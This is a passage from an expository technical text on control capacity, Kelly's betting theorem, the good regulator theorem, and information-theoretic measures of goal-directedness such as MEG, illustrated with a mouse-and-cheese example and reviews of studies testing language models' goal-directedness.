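where d is the size of the push as a multiple of the current deviation. If the deviation grows by a factor of a at each step, a controller can keep the average of its η-th power bounded when C is greater than log₂ a, and cannot when C is less.

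The two levers from earlier sections show how this differs from Shannon's capacity, which is 0.531 bits for both. Used as actuators, one reverses 10 per cent of pushes (B is 1 or −1) and the other does nothing in 46.9 per cent of cases (B is 1 or 0). For the average squared deviation, the results are:

| Actuator | Best push | Control capacity | Largest growth factor it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
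| Lever that reverses | 80% of the deviation | 0.737 bits | 1.67 |
| Lever that sticks | 100% of the deviation | 0.546 bits | 1.46 |

With the first lever, the controller tries to correct only 80 per cent of the deviation, because a reversed push increases it. The deviation falls to 20 per cent of its size nine times in ten and rises to 180 per cent otherwise, so its average square falls to 0.36 of its previous value. With the second lever, the average square falls only to 0.469 of its previous value, so the lever that sometimes reverses is the better actuator for this task.

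Control capacity depends on how much rare large deviations matter. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller can handle growth factors up to 2 if the deviation must never exceed a fixed limit, up to 3.61 if its average square must stay bounded, and up to 6.0 if only its average logarithm must stay bounded. The last and weakest requirement has a counterpart to the converse of Shannon's theorem. Under mild conditions on B, if the growth factor is too large to meet this requirement, the probability that the deviation exceeds any given limit approaches 1, whatever the controller does.

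The weakest version sometimes overstates control. This control capacity is infinite if B takes some non-zero value with positive probability, as it does for both levers. The controller can keep choosing the push that would be right for that value until one push moves the system exactly to the target. Without disturbances, the system then stays there.

### Kelly's theorem

Ranade and Sahai say the theory of investment helped inspire control capacity. That theory's original result came from John Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Suppose two horses are equally likely to win each race, and a winning bet returns twice the stake. Before each race, a gambler receives a tip that is right 90 per cent of the time. How fast can the gambler's wealth grow in the long run?

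The best strategy is to divide all the money in proportion to the horses' chances, with 90 per cent on the horse in the tip and 10 per cent on the other. Wealth then multiplies by 1.8 when the tip is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. The average of log₂ of these factors is

0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits per race

This is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the winner. Without tips, the growth rate is zero. After 20 races, the gambler with tips typically has nearly 1,600 times the original stake. Kelly's theorem is that side information raises the best growth rate by its mutual information with the winner, whatever the odds, as long as the gambler bets everything in each race. The theorem is operational because it ties mutual information to the growth of a fortune, which has nothing to do with codes or messages.

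The theorem holds only if the gambler's goal is long-run growth. A gambler who wants the highest average wealth should put everything on the horse in the tip. That multiplies average wealth by 1.8 per race, but the gambler has an 88 per cent chance of being ruined within 20 races. The theorem also requires that the gambler can bet separately on each possible winner. For investments in general, mutual information is only an upper limit on the gain. For example, a perfect forecast that all stocks will rise by the same amount does not help an investor choose between them.

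### Does a good controller need a model?

These results concern how much information a controller receives. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and Ashby addressed what a controller must represent internally. They proved that, among regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome, the simplest always respond to the same state of the system in the same way.

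Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its response is a function of the system's state. This is a very weak sense of "model", since even a heater stuck at one setting would qualify if that setting were best in all weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the state it responds to. Its criterion for success is low entropy in the outcome, which a regulator can also achieve by failing reliably.

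Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator first receives data about a hidden state and stores a summary of it. It then learns which task it faces and must act on the summary alone. A nurse writing notes for a doctor is in a similar position if she does not know what the doctor will have to decide. If the possible tasks are varied enough, any two different sets of beliefs about the hidden state call for different actions in at least one task, so an optimal summary must preserve the full probability distribution over hidden states that the data justify. Such a summary is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the result requires optimal performance on a wide range of tasks.

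In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues showed that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives new input. Their theorem covers many more systems than Conant and Ashby's, including simple ones with no obvious model inside. But the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, so the theorem does not show that the agent contains a separate mechanism for representing the world.

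## Measuring goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well a goal predicts a system's decisions with how well random guessing does.

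### Predictions from a goal

A goal does not predict anything until we say how well the system pursues it. If we assumed perfect pursuit, one mistake would rule the goal out. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of success. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random way of doing that well. This follows Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which tells us to assume nothing beyond the stated constraint. The score comes from whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

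MEG = max over m of the average of Σ [log m(D) − log(1/N)]

Here m(D) is the probability that policy m assigns to the system's actual decision D, given what the system observed, and N is the number of options. The sum is over decisions, and the average is over the system's own behaviour.

The running example is a mouse that smells whether cheese is to its left or right and goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is the rationality parameter. With β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. A negative β makes it avoid the cheese.

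The model predicts the real mouse best when it also succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.500 nats, compared with −0.693 for chance. MEG is the difference, 0.193 nats or 0.278 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

Fitting β keeps the score from depending on the unit of utility. If we fixed β at 1, the model would expect the mouse to succeed 88 per cent of the time, and doubling the utilities would raise this to 98 per cent. The average log probability for the 80 per cent mouse would fall from −0.527 to −0.818, which is worse than chance. (The paper gives −0.13 and −0.018 for this comparison, but those figures fit a mouse that never misses.)

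### Several decisions in a row

A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken there. To calculate MEG in one, MacDermott and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Brian Ziebart developed for inferring goals from behaviour:

1. Choose a starting value for β.
2. Work backwards from the last decision. The soft value Q of an action is the utility it brings plus the average soft value of the next state, which is (1/β) ln Σ e^(βQ) over the actions available there.
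3. Let the model choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ).
4. Subtract the model's expected utility from the system's. Raise β if the difference is positive and lower it if it is negative.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the two match.

Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one.

For example, a mouse must make two correct turns in a maze to reach some cheese. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1, and every other ending has a utility of 0. The mouse makes each turn correctly 80 per cent of the time, so it reaches the cheese in 64 per cent of runs. The model matches this rate when β is 1.67. It then predicts a correct first turn 76 per cent of the time and, after a correct first turn, a correct second turn 84 per cent of the time. After a wrong first turn the mouse can no longer reach the cheese, so the model predicts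 either second turn with equal probability. The mouse scores 0.487 bits per run, a little less than the 0.556 bits for two separate choices at 0.278 bits each.

Step 4 uses only the system's expected utility because, when we add the logarithms of the model's probabilities over a run, everything cancels except β times the total utility and a constant. In a Markov decision process, two systems with the same expected utility for a known goal therefore get the same MEG. Another mouse that reached the cheese in 64 per cent of runs would get the same score, even if all its mistakes came at the second turn.

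MEG is the smallest relative entropy from chance among policies with the same expected utility as the system. When the system makes a single choice whose results are certain, and does better than chance, MEG equals the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure with chance as the default. The mouse therefore gets the same 0.278 bits as the agent that made a coin land heads 80 per cent of the time.

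### What the theorems establish

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the score:

- Adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged.
- MEG is at least 0 and at most the sum of log N over all decisions. Acting at random scores 0, and a policy that is the only optimal one scores the maximum.
- MEG is 0 if the decisions cannot affect the utility.

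The last of these internal properties answers part of a critique by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They accept that MEG gives every mouse there a score of 0, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour would count as equally directed at cheese. The objection works only if we divide the score by its maximum. Without that division, a score of 0 means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance.

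In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 under any formalization that gives all the routes equal utility, because every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random policy is to choose uniformly at random. Rajcic and Søgaard, however, think the score depends on how we formalize "affecting" the utility.

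Researchers often do not know what a system's goal might be. They may suspect, for instance, that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MEG is the highest score for any utility function in some class, such as all functions of a chosen set of target variables. The score depends heavily on which targets are chosen. If the only target is the mouse's final position, the 80 per cent mouse scores 0, because it ends up on the left and the right equally often and no fixed preference for one side predicts its moves. If the cheese's position is also a target, the score is again 0.278 bits. For the same reason, an agent that follows instructions will look goal-directed only if the instruction is among the targets.

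**Pseudo-terminal goals.** One theorem compares nearer and more distant goals. Let T be a distant target and S a set of nearer variables. If the decisions tell us nothing more about T once we know S, then

MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

To prove this, we can turn any utility function on T into one on S by giving each value of S the average utility of the values of T that follow from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the maximum-entropy policies are also the same. Goals defined on S can therefore predict behaviour at least as well as goals defined on T.

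Suppose a mouse always chooses cheese when offered cheese, bread or an empty dish, and either food relieves its hunger. If the target is relief from hunger, the best model gives cheese and bread equal probability, and MEG is 0.585 bits. If the target is which food the mouse gets, MEG is 1.585 bits. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we don't need to look far into the future for evidence of goals, because an agent directed at next week's events must also appear directed at tomorrow's. A higher score for the nearer target therefore does not show that it is the agent's ultimate goal.

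### CliffWorld

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from one top corner to the other along the edge of a cliff. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares give −10 and all other squares give −1. Wind pushes the agent one square further up than intended 30 per cent of the time. The researchers measured MEG for the actual reward function and for an unknown one, which they represented with a small neural network. The scores are in nats per run.

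| Policy | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal region of length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

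An ε-greedy policy acts at random in a fraction ε of steps and takes the best action in the rest. Both scores fall towards zero as ε grows.

MacDermott and colleagues write that the score for the known reward decreased as the goal region grew and the task became easier. The score decreased only until the region reached a length of 3, then rose from 16.8 to 18.9. The score for an unknown reward stayed high throughout, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and so also fits a narrower, harder goal.

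In the first row, the unknown reward scores lower than the known one, although the best of many goals should predict at least as well as any one of them. This can happen because the search over neural networks can fail to find the best goal, so it gives only a lower bound.

The two scores also differ about elevenfold at ε = 0.1. A random step beside a cliff can lose a lot of reward, so an agent that takes a few of them probably earns little more than a mediocre agent would, and the score for the known reward depends only on what the agent earns. The neural network can assign reward to whichever squares the agent visits, so the second score is closer to a measure of how predictable the agent's route is.

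### How fast the evidence accumulates

MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. We can turn this into a prediction about how long an observer must watch. (The calculation below and its link to Stein's lemma are a derivation made here, not a published result.)

An observer wants to know whether a mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time or moves at random. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the first hypothesis is true, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

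0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats per decision

This is the mouse's MEG. Starting from even odds, the observer needs ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats of evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1, which takes about 24 decisions at 0.193 nats each.

The number of decisions needed varies by chance. After 24 decisions, the odds have reached 100 to 1 in only about 46 per cent of cases. An observer who watches until the odds reach 100 to 1 will see between 24 and 26 decisions on average. If the mouse moves at random, the chance that the odds ever reach 100 to 1 is at most 1 per cent.

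Stein's lemma, a standard result on hypothesis testing, extends this to every possible test. As in the earlier result on detecting an optimizer, the false-alarm rate of the best reliable test shrinks by a fixed number of bits per decision in the long run. Here that number is D, the relative entropy of the mouse's behaviour from chance, which is 0.278 bits, the same as the mouse's MEG.

When the goal model describes the system's behaviour exactly, a theorem therefore connects MEG to the task of telling the system apart from chance. When the model does not fit exactly, MEG is lower than D. For example, a mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, so its MEG for cheese is 0. But its behaviour is one bit per decision away from chance, and an observer who suspected the habit could reach odds of 128 to 1 against chance in seven trials.

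The same calculation applies to whole runs of tasks with several decisions, because the environment's random outcomes are equally likely under both hypotheses, so their probabilities cancel. The optimal policy in the original CliffWorld scores 37.8 nats, so one run typically gives odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1. With ε = 0.5, the score for the known reward is 0.20 nats, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 23 runs.

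These figures assume that the observer names the goal before seeing the behaviour. Someone who picks the best of 1,000 candidate goals afterwards should subtract up to 10 bits from the total. In this example, 36 of the mouse's decisions provide 10 bits.

Estimating MEG from a small sample causes a similar problem. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over observed runs gives an unbiased estimate, but fitting β to the same runs pushes the estimate up. If a mouse moves at random in two trials, half the time it gets the same result in both, either finding the cheese twice or missing it twice. The fitted model then predicts the result perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.5 bits although the true value is 0. The bias disappears as the sample grows.

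### Choices that change the score

Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we measure it against its own actions and allow any utility function, because some function rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure may score close to 0, so they conclude that a low score is a lack of evidence for goals and does not show that the system has none.

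The score also depends on how we list the options. Suppose we record three separate ways of moving away from the cheese and one way of moving towards it. A mouse choosing uniformly at random now finds the cheese only a quarter of the time, so the score of a mouse that finds it 80 per cent of the time rises from 0.278 to 0.961 bits. A mouse that finds it half the time scores 0.208 bits instead of 0. Yudkowsky's method of counting outcomes has the same weakness, since "uniform chance" has no meaning until someone has divided up the possibilities.

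A mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores 1 bit, as much as one that always finds it, because multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score. That is reasonable if the mouse is avoiding cheese, but a mouse that wants cheese and has a faulty sense of smell would also get 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple correction of making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

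MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations that occur. If the cheese is always yellow and nothing else is, "go to the cheese" and "go to the yellow thing" get the same score, and telling them apart requires a new maze. Two policies that differ only in their first action can get very different scores if that action sends them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how behaviour changes under deliberate interventions, but leave this to future work. Even the basic calculation requires running other policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

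Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals come in endless variants. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by some margin, and a mouse may want this cheese or any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method models one agent in an environment without other decision-makers. If two mice race for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and the calculation becomes a game theory problem that grows exponentially.

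They conclude from this that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Their examples don't require so strong a conclusion, because anyone who uses the same targets, options and class of goals will calculate the same number. But the examples show that a score means little unless those choices are reported with it.

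### Agents and devices

A high MEG rules out chance but not a simple mechanism. A thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is cold can score the full 1 bit per decision, although the rule "heat when cold" predicts its behaviour just as well as a goal does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system, as a device that responds to inputs or as an agent that optimizes something. An observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions and updates them with Bayes' rule.

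In their test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four balloons. The agent hypothesis treats each balloon as equally likely to be the goal, and all error rates as equally likely. The device hypothesis covers rules in which the next move depends on the last move and what is directly ahead. These two factors give 24 possible situations, and there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table shows how surprising each path was under each hypothesis, measured as minus the natural logarithm of its probability.

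| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

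The verdicts depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. The path along the walls might have looked like an agent's if "avoid walls" had been one of the goals. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Its path had a surprise of 92.1 if the triangle was an agent with one fixed goal, 64.5 if it was a device, and 30.3 if it was an agent that could change goals.

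The hypotheses did not include uniform chance, which gives 100 random moves a surprise of 138.6, lower than either the device or the agent hypothesis. The "device" result in the last row therefore means only that the device hypothesis explained the moves less badly than the agent hypothesis. Chance would also beat the agent hypothesis for the first path, with a surprise of 34.7.

This method penalizes an observer for considering more goals. Giving each of four balloons equal weight adds 2 bits of surprise to the correct one, so the observer gains nothing by adding goals after the fact. Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who lets a device follow any computable rule and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs work out the best way to reach a goal and then follow it, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. The evidence for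 agency therefore has a limit, however long we watch. They suggest also penalizing programs for running time, which weakens this effect. The evidence that MEG measures has no such limit, because MEG compares the goal's predictions with chance, which cannot reproduce a planner's behaviour.

### Measures of autonomy

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in 2008 that doesn't refer to goals. In its simplest form it is the mutual information between a system's past and its next state, given what has happened in its environment, so it measures how far the system determines its own behaviour. A traffic light that alternates between red and green whatever the traffic does has 1 bit of autonomy. The 80 per cent mouse has none, because its next move depends only on the smell and on chance. MEG would rank the mouse above the traffic light if the light's goal were to keep cars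 moving and its fixed schedule did no better than chance.

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that affects how well it maintains itself. They measure it by how much worse the system would become at maintaining itself if someone scrambled that information and left everything else alone. If the mouse starves without cheese, its information about where the cheese is counts as semantic, because scrambling it would cut the mouse's success from 80 to 50 per cent, but its information about the colour of the walls does not. Their approach uses the system's continued existence in place of the utility function that a researcher must supply or search for in MEG.

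### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that measures such as MEG equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in ability. The objection is correct for a known goal in a Markov decision process, where MEG depends only on expected utility. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that tries hard can get the same score as a lazy mouse with a good one. They proposed a ratio instead:

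(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

If random choices build a tower 14 centimetres high, a model builds one of 16, and its abilities would allow 17, it scores 0.67.

To find out how well a model could perform with the abilities it had, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each height measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so repeating the measurements gave a better estimate. The researchers first recorded how accurately each model estimated heights when that was its only job, then simulated how high its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building.

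In March and April 2025 they tested eight models, now several generations old. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still did not make full use of its abilities. The method assumes that short tasks require less motivation than long ones. It also assumes that a model understands how the parts of a task fit together, because otherwise poor planning would look like a lack of effort.

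Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids it could see in full. It chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. When they placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its poor moves went towards the key.

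They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction got about 70 to 75 per cent of cells right and blurred the positions of the agent and the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these moves would have been right by chance, since a different map makes different moves optimal. Over all moves, the real grid still predicted the model's behaviour better than the reconstructed map did. Changing the activity in a single layer also did not change the model's moves, so the study does not establish that the model acts on this map.

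Neither study calculated MEG, but both reveal a problem with it. A model that competently follows a faulty map loses utility, and this loss would count as weaker goal-directedness if MEG were calculated from the real environment. Examining the system's internals does not necessarily solve this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and classifiers that read the networks' raw weights failed to identify which task each had learned. Arghal and colleagues had more success with activity recorded during the task, in a setting where they already knew the model's goal.

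### The same mouse measured three ways

The mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and each choice has a certain result. Its empowerment over whether it gets the cheese is therefore 1 bit. If the default is a random move, getting the cheese scores 1 bit of optimization power and missing it scores 0, so the expected optimization power is 0.8 bits. Its MEG is 0.278 bits. Here are the same measures for mice with other habits:

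| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Empowerment | Expected optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 80% | 1 bit | 0.8 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Empowerment is the same in every row because it depends on what the mouse could do. Expected optimization power rises steadily with success, and even the random mouse gets half a bit. MEG depends on how far the mouse's success is from chance in either direction.

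A value in bits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, but the unit doesn't identify which probabilities were compared. Empowerment compares the result of each action with the average result over the best mixture of actions. Optimization power uses the probability of doing at least as well by default, and MEG compares two predictions of the mouse's decisions. Similarly, energy and torque can both be measured in newton-metres, but adding them makes no sense. Dividing the mouse's 0.8 bits of optimization power by its 1 bit of empowerment does not give its efficiency. That ratio would double if we listed three ways of going away from the cheese, because optimization power would rise to 1.6 bits and empowerment would stay at 1 bit.

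The measures can move in opposite directions. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish potential empowerment, which covers everything an agent could do, from actual empowerment, which accounts for its preferences. In their maze, one arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and an agent that enters either arm cannot leave. A cue at a third location shows which arm has the cheese. The agent's potential empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 1.585 bits after it visits the cue, and 0 once it enters an arm. But an agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0 throughout.

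For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the mutual information between its choice and the result, given where the cheese is, is 0.722 bits, which is 1 bit minus its MEG. If training made the mouse go to the cheese every time, its MEG would rise by 0.722 bits and this mutual information would fall by the same amount, to zero. Its expected optimization power would rise by 0.2 bits, and its potential empowerment would stay at 1 bit.
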